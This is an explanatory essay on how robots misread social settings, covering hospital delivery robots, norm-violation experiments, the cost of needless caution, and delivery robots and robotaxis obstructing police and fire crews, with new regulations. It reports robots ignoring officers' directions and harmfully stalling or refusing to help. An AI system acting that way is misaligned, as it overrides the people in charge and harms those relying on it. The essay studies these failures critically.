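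*Language as a Sensor* (2026) combined a robot's camera images with predictions of an object's location based on spoken descriptions. When the predictions were too confident, the robot's estimate was worse than if it had ignored the descriptions. Once the robot had ruled out the true location, later images couldn't correct the error.

The same reasoning applies to testing. La Malfa and colleagues ran 5,552 episodes but treated 16 buildings as the sample for most of their statistics, because runs in one building share its layout and furniture. A hospital that films 62 doors for a minute each collects over 100,000 frames but at most 62 independent samples, and fewer if the doors are all on one ward.

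## How unequal the costs of the two errors are

Even a robot with perfectly calibrated probabilities needs to know how bad each error is. The hospital's figure, which makes an intrusion 20 times as bad as a needless wait, is invented. At the half-open door, the robot should wait only if the true ratio is above about six to one. Most people would probably guess that it is. The evidence supports that guess, but less firmly than one might expect, mainly because researchers have seldom measured both errors on the same scale.

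### One robot on two kinds of ward

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, used ethnographic fieldwork to study how hospital staff worked with a delivery robot. The post-partum units, where mothers recover after giving birth, made the robot part of their routine, but the medical units resisted it. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The robot also often broke down in busy, cluttered corridors.

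The robot was Aethon's TUG, a box on wheels that tells people aloud when it has arrived. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post on the research, quotes staff. A worker on the post-natal ward called the robot "my buddy". On the oncology ward, a nursing staff member who was on the phone told it to shut up and threatened to kick its camera if it announced itself again. Some staff did kick it. Others felt "disrespected", and one, who always stood aside for patients, found it insulting that the robot "just barrels right on".

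TUG behaved the same way on both wards, but its behavior suited only the post-natal one. An adaptive robot that mistook the oncology ward for the post-natal one would behave in much the same way, so this is close to a field test of a misreading. It tests only one of the two errors, though, because neither ward had a robot that was too careful. According to Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?*, the post-natal unit also had fewer critical situations and a maintenance worker who was always there to load the linen, so oncology staff might have disliked even a well-mannered robot. Aethon took the complaints seriously enough to use the findings to improve TUG's design, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010).

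Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports on a more recent case, the one-armed delivery robot Moxi. The MultiCare hospital group introduced it in Washington state and had 14 in use at the peak. Nurses said that it got lost, called for help at lift buttons and eventually needed a human handler. They didn't trust it with blood samples, because a late sample has to be drawn again. One nurse said it wedged a colleague into the corner of a lift, and she had to ride to the robot's floor before she could get out. Some also resented the money spent on robots while they were asking for more staff. One hospital dropped Moxi in July 2024 and another in August 2025, when managers wrote that its use "was not extensive".

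Moxi's maker replied that these early deployments helped it improve how the robot uses lifts, and says that nearly 100 Moxis have completed over 1.3 million tasks elsewhere. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used the robot. Five confirmed they still used it, and the rest didn't answer.

Nearly all of the nurses' complaints about Moxi were that it did its job badly. Behaving rudely can make staff hate a robot, as it did with TUG, but being useless seems to be enough to get one removed.

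The complaints in both cases also come from staff, so they reveal little about how patients experience an intrusion. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), health-care workers rated delivery robots as more ethically acceptable than robots that help patients into bed or monitor their vital signs. This suggests that staff are wary of robots that watch patients as well as robots that handle them. But the workers were judging the robots' jobs and were not asked how bad a mistake would be.

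### Robots that break norms on purpose

Researchers distinguish social errors from performance errors. A performance error, such as taking a parcel to the wrong floor, makes people think less of the robot's ability to do its task. Lee and colleagues define a social error as behaviour that departs from what the user expects and makes the robot seem less socially competent. Of the two misreadings at the hospital door, driving in on a patient is a social error, while waiting outside an office is a performance error, because it is polite but makes the delivery late. To compare the two, a hospital has to weigh rudeness against poor service.

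In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (2020), Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues had 80 people at Yale each play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot. Between rounds 11 and 20, the robot did something unusual the first two times it lost. For 20 people, it cheated by changing its hand gesture to win. For others, it swore or told them that they "still suck at this game". A control group saw it stretch its hand.

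All three violations provoked visible emotion far more often than the stretching did. But swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating brought more anger, confusion and surprise. The researchers also measured what share of the words a person spoke to the robot came in those two rounds. Two rounds out of 30 are 6.7% of the game, so a share near 6.7% means the event drew no extra comment.

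| The robot... | Share of words spoken in the two rounds | Difference from stretching, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| stretched its hand | 6.5% | – |
| swore | 10.1% | 0.2 |
| insulted the player | 15.1% | 0.4 |
| cheated | 35.5% | 1.1 |

With only 20 people per group, the estimates of these effects are imprecise. The effect of an insult could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about one standard deviation. But the survey afterwards showed a similar pattern. People rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest than each of the others, while the insulting robot seemed more knowledgeable than the one that stretched.

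Rudeness sometimes does little harm. A volunteer in a laboratory game can laugh at a robot that swears, though a patient who has just had bad news probably wouldn't. Unlike swearing, cheating took a win away from the player. A robot that drives in on a patient takes away her privacy, which may make the intrusion more like cheating than swearing, but nobody has tested that.

Conversational errors had a larger effect in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026). Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the set-up. Fifty men talked with a Pepper robot that a hidden operator controlled. For half of them, it gestured, nodded and made eye contact; for the others, it said the same things without moving. Pepper made no errors in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted,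 made irrelevant remarks and defended its advice with bad logic. Its influence, measured by how often the men changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell by more than half. Trust dropped sharply for both versions, but lower trust was associated with less influence only for the expressive robot.

That fall can't be attributed to bad manners alone, because a person who hears an illogical argument has good reason to ignore the advice, however polite the speaker. The errors also came last in the main design, when the men may have been tired of the robot. Topoglu and colleagues checked this with a different order and found only small effects in the same direction. The researchers point out in IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* that all the participants were young men and met the same model of robot.

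In Lawrence's *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (2023), a robot competed with people in a scavenger hunt and made a disruptive noise in a laboratory they knew others shared, a violation that a misreading could easily cause. The robot also stole the player's object, damaged boxes marked "fragile" and used up part of the player's turn. People who met this robot trusted it less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort than a control group. But everyone in the experimental group saw all four violations, so the effect of the noise alone is unknown.

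### The same behaviour in different settings

These experiments compare good and bad behaviour in one place. To measure the cost of a misreading, researchers would have to show people both sets of manners in both settings and compare the scores:

`cost of intruding = score(patient's-room norms in a patient's room) − score(office norms in a patient's room)`

`cost of needless care = score(office norms in an office) − score(patient's-room norms in an office)`

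Suppose that people rated the right manners 8 out of 10 in each setting, office manners in a patient's room 2, and patient's-room manners in an office 7. The first error would lower the rating by 6 points and the second by 1. At that ratio, the robot should wait if the chance that it is at a patient's room is above 1/7, or about 14%, so it would only just choose to wait at the half-open door. The true ratio could well be higher, because a scale whose lowest score is 1 leaves little room to separate an awkward moment from a humiliating one.

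No published study appears to have measured all four scores, but several have varied the setting or the people in it. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020) asked observers how appropriate 16 robot actions would be in simulated scenes with different groupings of people, children and animals, sometimes with music playing. It compared the same actions under different circumstances, as a test of misreading must, but every scene took place in the same living room.

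In *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), physicians at a hospital rated ten videos of a robot in medical and everyday scenes. They found it about equally acceptable in both, at roughly 82% on average. The robot was running software designed to take account of people in every scene, so the physicians never saw it behave in a way that was wrong for the setting. Their ratings therefore don't show how much they would have minded such a mistake, or whether they hold robots to a higher standard around patients.

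Comparisons are rougher when robots are studied in real public places. *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (2026) placed a talking robot head in a library, a tourist office and a building authority. Visitors found it less useful at the building authority, but the study may have had too few participants to detect such differences reliably, and the hosts had influenced what the robot wore.

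In Dubai, an organisation ran the same delivery robot at the Expo 2020 world fair and in a residential area. *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025) reports that fair visitors expected the robot to talk and play with them. When it announced that it was making a delivery, they blocked its way, and when it tried to go round them, they kept playing. Behaviour that made sense for a courier was wrong for the fair, where being too businesslike also caused problems.

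An office and a daycare centre would make a cleaner test. Francis and colleagues point out that a robot may need to drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office, even if the two have identical floor plans. Researchers could film one robot at two speeds in one building, furnished first as an office and then as a daycare centre, to obtain all four scores.

### What excess caution costs

People can lose a lot of trust in a robot that doesn't help. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, each player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them. The robot declined for 30 seconds because it was helping somebody out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Players' trust averaged about 8 out of 10 just before the refusal. Afterward, it averaged 4.3 among players the robot told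 only that it was busy, and 4.7 among those it also told why.

As far as one can compare the two, this is a bigger reaction than swearing produced at Yale, even though the robot had done nothing rude. It suggests designers shouldn't treat a failure to help as nearly harmless. A late parcel is far less serious than a fire, though, so the figure is better evidence about emergencies than about routine deliveries.

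For routine deliveries, a hospital can measure the delay. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* uses 33,079 real transport requests from a German university hospital to simulate two robots. The robots drive at 54 metres a minute, while people walk at 72. Somebody must load and unload the robot, so every trip includes requests for help. When the dispatching software was set only to limit lateness, 46% of robot trips started when every transport worker was busy. The robot then interrupts someone or waits at a door until someone comes.

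A more cautious rule, which sent a robot only if idle workers could serve it, halved the calls to staff. It also slightly reduced lateness, mostly because it sent fewer robots. Caution had no downside here, because the alternative was to send a slow robot to people who had no time for it. Even so, average lateness was lowest when people carried everything themselves.

That finding limits how much a hospital can lose through an overcautious robot, because little is lost when a robot that saves little work hesitates. The same paper cites a seven-month field study on a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot combined with a communication app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. On such a ward, a needless wait may count for less than one point.

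Asking and announcing can be riskier than waiting. Research on hospital wards has linked interruptions of nurses to errors in giving medication. The interruptions may not have caused the errors, but if even a few did, a robot that politely announces itself to a nurse counting out tablets could do more harm than one that waits in silence.

### Costs that build up

Small social errors can add up quickly. In about 3,500 minutes of Lee and colleagues' recordings of people talking with a tabletop robot, 43% of 10,353 labels marked an error. Annotators often labelled the same moment, so the rate of separate errors is uncertain, but it is roughly between one every 50 seconds and one every two and a half minutes.

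It is unclear whether each repetition does more or less harm than the one before. At Yale, fewer people reacted visibly to the second curse or insult, perhaps because the robot repeated it word for word. On the oncology ward, hearing the same announcement repeatedly made staff angrier. The ward is the better evidence for hospitals, because two curses in one game are a poor guide to the effect of months of interruptions.

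The hospital can also include the risk that staff stop using the robot. Suppose that each needless wait has a 1 in 500 chance of making a ward give up on it, and that the hospital values this loss at 1,000 points. A wait then counts for 1 + 2 = 3 points, and the threshold for following patient's-room norms rises from 4.8% to 3/23, or about 13%. But intrusions can also make a ward give up on the robot. If one intrusion in 50 did so, each would count for 40 points instead of 20, and the threshold would fall back to 3/43, or about 7%. Counting the risk of abandonment for only one of the errors would therefore make the threshold too high or too low.

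### People who never chose the robot

Everyone in the laboratory experiments had agreed to meet a robot, and most could expect it to be interesting. The nurse in the lift had not agreed to anything, and neither has a patient whose door opens. The parcel may not be for them, so they may bear the burden of the robot without any benefit. Mutlu and Forlizzi found resistance where staff saw this imbalance.

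A patient also has fewer ways to respond. A visitor at the fair could play with the robot and leave when he got bored, and the staff in oncology could shout at TUG or kick it. Someone who is half dressed, in pain or attached to a drip may not even be able to turn away. An ethics committee is very unlikely to let researchers send a robot in on such a person to see how much she minds. Experiments with volunteers therefore probably understate the harm that intrusions do, and researchers are least able to directly measure the entry that matters most in the hospital's table.

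### Which figures a hospital can fill in

The evidence is easier to use if the hospital looks at one choice at a time.

| Choice | Too casual in a patient's room | Too careful in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Drive in, or wait | Staff dislike interruptions; the cost to patients is a guess | The robot's log can give the delay; how much people mind is a guess |
| Camera on or off | A guess | Engineers can test how much worse the robot steers |
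| Ordinary or low voice | Staff on a busy ward objected strongly to announcements | Staff can count how often people miss the message |

The case for treating an intrusion as much worse than a wait rests mainly on what people already believe about privacy and illness. Those beliefs are a reasonable basis for a rule, and a robot shouldn't drive in on patients just because nobody has measured how much worse an intrusion is. But these beliefs don't justify treating wrongly casual manners as 20 times worse than wrongly careful ones in every setting, since people laughed off some rude behaviour and lost trust in a robot that only made them wait.

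Field evidence can also correct individual entries. The hospital assigned a cost of only 1 point to speaking in an ordinary voice in a patient's room, so the robot announced its parcel in that voice at the half-open door. After the complaints from oncology, the hospital might raise that cost to 4 for busy wards. If the cost of speaking too softly in an office is 0.4, the threshold for lowering its voice would then fall from 29% to 9%, and the robot would speak softly at the door.

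### Whether an explanation or apology helps

Explaining the refusal made little difference at first in the firefighting game, where trust fell by 3.2 points with an explanation and 3.9 without one. By the end, players who had heard the reason rated their trust at 7.9, almost the same as before the refusal, while the others had recovered only to 6.2. But scores on a longer questionnaire fell by about 6 points out of 100 in both groups, so the explanation may have repaired people's trust at that moment better than their general opinion of the robot.

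Webb and colleagues review earlier research on trust repair, which had mixed results. An apology helped when people attributed the robot's error to a lack of competence. Blaming outside circumstances worked better than admitting to a lapse of integrity, which is troubling if we want robots to be honest. When a robot kept making errors, no strategy fully restored trust. The expressive Pepper study did not test whether an apology would have helped.

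People may also care more about what the robot does next than about what it says. In *Perceived Appropriateness* (Zhou, 2025), people strongly preferred that a robot move aside and stop after behaving inappropriately in a narrow space, whatever it had done wrong. This would suit a hospital corridor, but a robot that has intruded on a patient should leave the room.

A robot has to notice an error before it can repair it. Zhou trained programs to use people's movements, emotions and attention to detect how appropriate they found a robot's driving. The programs were right 68% of the time when software estimated the emotions and attention, and 79% when people reported these themselves. A robot that has mistaken a patient's room for an office has no reason to suspect a mistake unless it detects people's reactions, so it will often leave without apologising. If its camera has filmed somebody undressed,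 an apology cannot undo that.

Needless caution is much easier to explain, because the robot's software registers when it is being cautious. The robot can tell an office worker that it waited in case there was a patient inside. If the explanation halved the cost of a needless wait to 0.5 points while an intrusion still cost 20, the threshold would fall from 4.8% to about 2.4%, which is a reason to make a robot that can explain itself well more careful at doors.

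## Whether stopping is safe: robots at police and fire scenes

Most of the case for caution depends on the assumption that standing still is close to the least harmful thing a robot can do. Police and fire scenes have tested that assumption on real streets. When police close a street, the norms change, even though the street looks much the same and the map doesn't change. People must leave, obey officers and stay behind the tape. A robot that stops there exactly as designed can still be badly in the way.

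### The delivery robot in Chandler

On 15 June 2026, police and a SWAT team in Chandler, Arizona, were investigating a possible weapons-related incident when Dot, a robot owned by the food delivery company DoorDash, drove up with an order. According to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, which draws on the local station KPNX, officers directed the robot to turn around, but it kept moving towards the police perimeter. The SWAT team set off a flash-bang, a device that stuns people with light and noise, at a home. Dot stayed in the area until a DoorDash technician took it away in a truck. ClickOnDetroit's *DoorDash robot rolls up on SWAT standoff* (2026) reports that police confirmed nobody on the SWAT team had placed an order.

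DoorDash said the robot had behaved as designed, stopping and waiting while the police managed the scene (Prada, 2026, *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*). This doesn't quite match local reports that the robot kept going after officers told it to turn back. Both accounts can be true if it drove on for a while and then stopped.

The reports also disagree about how much the robot disrupted the operation. ClickOnDetroit says it entered the active scene and forced officers to call for help, while Prada concludes that it didn't directly interfere. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) dates the event to the week of 24 June, which must be wrong, because ClickOnDetroit published the story on 19 June. At least two of the reports retell the same station's coverage, so their agreement on the other details is weaker evidence than agreement between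 independent reports would be.

Even if the company's account is right, stopping was the wrong fallback for the setting. On an ordinary pavement, stopping gives people time to walk round the robot, but in Chandler officers had ordered it to leave, so standing still went against their order. It also meant a technician had to fetch the robot from a place that police wanted people to stay out of.

The kind of error is harder to identify. The robot could have been designed to stop for anything unexpected and not have detected the police at all. It could also have recognised a police scene and had no response except waiting. In either case, it apparently had no working way to take an order from an officer.

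Other delivery robots have similar fallbacks. University of Arizona's *Delivery Robots are Ready to Take Your Order* describes a campus robot that is programmed to wait and assess the situation, and that can ask a remote operator for help in rare cases. Landymore's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* reports that in Hollywood in April 2026, two robots met on a pavement where police and paramedics were attending to a man in distress, and both stopped. One backed away after half a minute. The other stayed less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the paramedics had wheeled the man away.

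### A cameraman lifts the tape

In an earlier Los Angeles case, a person made the mistake. On 13 September 2022, police were outside Hollywood High School responding to a report of a shooting that turned out to be a hoax. William Gude, who films police activity in the city, told Gizmodo (*Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*) that a delivery robot kept trying to get round the yellow tape until a cameraman lifted the tape. The robot, called Connie in American Police Beat's *Food delivery robot drives through LAPD active crime scene in viral video* (2022), then drove past a group of officers.

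Serve Robotics, the robot's maker, told Gizmodo that its robots are supposed to reroute and not cross tape. The human supervisor had believed that somebody was waving the robot through, and the company blamed human error. The rule was suitable, but the supervisor misjudged who could make an exception to it, since a cameraman can lift police tape but has no authority to let anyone in.

This is a problem for any design that refers doubtful cases to a remote person, because the supervisor sees the scene largely through the robot's sensors and can misread it too. In Gude's account, the robot also kept trying to get round the tape, which isn't obviously rerouting and suggests that something had gone wrong before the cameraman stepped in.

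### Two accounts of the tape in Phoenix

On 20 November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi crossed police tape in Phoenix, where officers were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026) gives two versions of what happened. In the first, based on video and police statements, the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the intersection. An officer then contacted Waymo's support staff, who guided it out remotely.

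Waymo said that its empty car had already stopped beside a police vehicle when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to that vehicle's bumper. The tape came loose and fell in front of the car, which inched forward. The officer stepped in front of the car and signalled it to stop, and it did. After he spoke to Waymo's support staff, the car backed up and left by another street.

The video doesn't obviously settle whether the police or Waymo version is right. *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (Christiansen, 2026) describes the car crossing the tape into a blocked intersection, but that description would also fit a car rolling over fallen tape. If the police version is right, the car either failed to recognise the tape or had no norm against crossing it. Waymo's version suggests a subtler misreading, in which the car treated the tape as an obstacle and moved once it was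 gone. The street was still closed, as most human drivers who had just watched an officer put up the tape would have known.

### Fire scenes in San Francisco

The most detailed records come from San Francisco, where Waymo and Cruise were both running driverless cars in 2023. By 8 August, firefighters had written 55 reports of interference, according to Mission Local (2023). The examples below involve five cars, all Cruise's, and come from that article and the San Francisco Fire Department's reports.

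| Date in 2023 | What the car did | What the crew needed it to do | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Drove towards firefighters and their hoses | Stop | A firefighter shouted, banged on the bonnet and finally smashed a window |
| 24 January | Stopped on a hose, between an engine and its crew | Leave | The crew reached an operator, who needed another five minutes to move it |
| 20 April | Crept towards a burning building, close to firefighters | Stop, then leave | The crew blocked a wheel; an operator backed the car out after 8–10 minutes |
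| 26 April | Stopped behind an engine, where a ladder truck needed to park | Leave | An officer waved at it to go round, and it moved closer to the engine |
| 14 July | Blocked both places where a truck could set up its ladder at a burning block of flats | Leave | It had not moved after 30 seconds |

In some of the other reports, the cars seem simply to have failed to recognize the scene. On 21 March 2023, firefighters closed part of Clay Street with caution tape and warning boards because storm-damaged trolley wires were hanging low. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a wire on their roofs and dragged it half a block. They also went through a second line of tape. The transport agency had already cut the power. A live wire could have been far more dangerous.

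In other cases, a car had evidently detected something but responded badly. In June 2022, one stopped completely in front of hoses full of water, then drove over them at 10 to 15 miles an hour. California law forbids driving over a fire hose that is under a fire department's supervision. The car may have had no norm about hoses, or it may have misidentified them as harmless debris, and telling which would require the company's logs.

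Remote staff often contributed to the delay. In one case a Waymo representative told a fire officer that he couldn't move the car and that somebody would have to come and drive it. While they waited, the car turned round by itself. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation to the state regulator, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) report that both companies blamed some sample incidents on errors by their remote advisers. The presentation doesn't describe those errors, so it isn't clear how many resembled the mistake in Los Angeles.

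### Whether the robot should stop, leave or obey

In the San Francisco reports, neither always stopping nor always driving away would have worked as a fallback for every crew. The crews of 22 January and 20 April were trying to make a car stop, and a car that had left at once might have hit somebody. On 14 July, a stationary car was the problem for a crew trying to place a ladder.

Stopping can even break the law. Nicholson and colleagues point out that California bans stopping in an intersection or within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway. In June 2023, driverless Waymo cars blocked the same San Francisco fire engine in its station twice in one week, once for more than eight minutes. In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (2026), the city's fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said that Waymo cars were again frequently blocking stations and that "their default is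 to freeze."

In April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a fire met a rubbish truck standing in its lane. A Cruise car coming the other way stopped exactly alongside the truck, and together they blocked the road. Unlike the Cruise car, the truck's driver recognised that he had to clear the way, and the engine got through only after he ran back and moved the truck.

Driving on sometimes does less harm than stopping. Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff* describes a Waymo car in Los Angeles that turned past a suspect lying on the road while officers held him at gunpoint. Officers directed the car out, and it kept moving through the intersection. The police said the car hadn't affected their tactics. It should never have driven in, but if it had stopped there, officers would have had to work around it.

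Somebody is in charge at each of these scenes, and the robot should do what that person says. San Francisco's officials asked that cars respond immediately to directions from firefighters and police. To do this, a robot has to pick out the people with authority, read their gestures and ignore others, such as a cameraman who is trying to help. The evidence that current robots can do so is mixed. Waymo says the car in Phoenix obeyed an officer's signal to stop. But an Austin police lieutenant told WIRED that Waymo cars often fail to recognise or respond to officers, contrary to what the company had said.

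A brief stop is still a sensible first move for a robot that is unsure, because it gives officers a chance to signal and a remote operator a chance to look. Longer stops do more harm, and Nicholson and colleagues note that a fire can double in size in a minute. So a fallback for these scenes needs a second step, such as backing out the way the robot came if nobody is behind it. How safe that is depends on how well the robot can see hoses and people.

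### What regulators and firms changed

In July 2026, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, listed cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called the inability to detect and handle such situations "a functional insufficiency", as Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports. By that standard, a company can't excuse a car that blocks an ambulance by saying it stopped as designed, because the design itself is inadequate.

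Morrison also refused to treat emergency scenes as rare "edge cases". Axios' *Feds to Waymo no more excuses* (2026) gives the example of a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin while the car was picking up a passenger nearby. The regulator asked developers for solutions by the end of July but specified no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

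California has gone furthest. A state law in force since 1 July 2026, which FindLaw reproduces, gives emergency officials several ways to direct driverless cars:

- They can send the company an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass this on to its fleet.
- They can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice link on the car. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.
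- If the car has controls that let somebody on the spot move it, police and firefighters must have access to them in an emergency.

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company can lose its permit, at least temporarily, if its cars enter a marked zone, and police can send the company a formal notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

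A car that receives a geofencing message doesn't have to recognise a police scene from flares and tape. But an official has to send the message, and crews have the least time to spare in the first minutes of an emergency. In Waymo's account of Phoenix, the car was already at the intersection when the officer put up the tape, so a message would have had to arrive before the officer did. A car already inside the zone also has to get out without driving over a hose.

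The voice link could do more for cars already in the way. If it works as the law requires, crews like those who waited five to ten minutes in 2023 would reach someone within half a minute. But the law sets no deadline for moving the car, and much of the delay in 2023 came after crews had reached someone. The link also relies on remote operators, who have misjudged scenes before. The law covers only vehicles operating under the state's permits for driverless cars, so it would not have helped the officers in Arizona and probably doesn't apply to delivery robots on pavements.

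Another California rule penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). That limit is generous, since most of the delays that San Francisco's firefighters timed in 2023 lasted ten minutes or less, and the longest in Mission Local's selection lasted about 30.

Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July 2026, a Bay Area lawmaker introduced a bill in Congress for national standards, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

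The companies have publicly emphasised training emergency workers. Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) created a free online course on dealing with Waymo's cars, in addition to the company's in-person sessions. Waymo said it had trained more than 900 San Francisco police and firefighters by mid-2023. City officials replied that the training didn't address the problems they were having, and that a separate course for every company was a burden. Although training can teach firefighters whom to call, it doesn't improve the car's ability to recognise a hose.

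### What case reports cannot show

These cases don't show how often machines fail at emergency scenes, because nobody has reason to write a report when a robotaxi pulls over for an ambulance and then drives on. The blog Live in the Future uses a figure of 50,000 encounters a week between California's robotaxis and active emergency vehicles. That figure is unconfirmed, but if it were right and the cars handled 99.9% of those encounters well, 50 would still go wrong every week, enough for frequent news stories.

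Bad encounters go unrecorded too. Nicholson and colleagues had almost 600 reports of driverless-car incidents of all kinds and thought these were "likely a fraction" of the total. The companies didn't disclose how often their cars had obstructed emergency crews, and state regulators didn't collect data on it. The rise in reports is also hard to interpret. Most of the 55 fire reports date from May 2023 or later, when the companies were expanding, but crews may also have been reporting more of what they saw. In late April a senior officer at the San Francisco Fire Department, who believed many incidents were going unreported, had told commanders to make sure crews wrote them up.

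Chance plays a large part in which delivery robot cases become known. The videos of both Hollywood incidents, in 2022 and 2026, came from Gude's account, Film the Police LA. If he had been elsewhere on those days, there might be no public record of either. A robot that enters a police operation by mistake is also more newsworthy than one that turns round at the tape.

Case reports are also weak evidence about causes. Firefighters describe what a car did, and companies choose what to disclose about why. A bystander can't tell whether the car failed to detect the tape or detected it but had no norm for responding to it.

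The reports also don't show whether people do better. In one San Francisco case, human drivers stopped for a reversing fire engine and a Cruise car didn't, but human drivers block fire engines too, and firefighters have no special form for reporting that. California's new rules require companies to report miles driven and cases where a car becomes immobilised, which should give a rate of immobilisations per mile. A failure rate for emergency scenes would also need a count of the encounters that went well, which companies could probably get from their cars' recordings.
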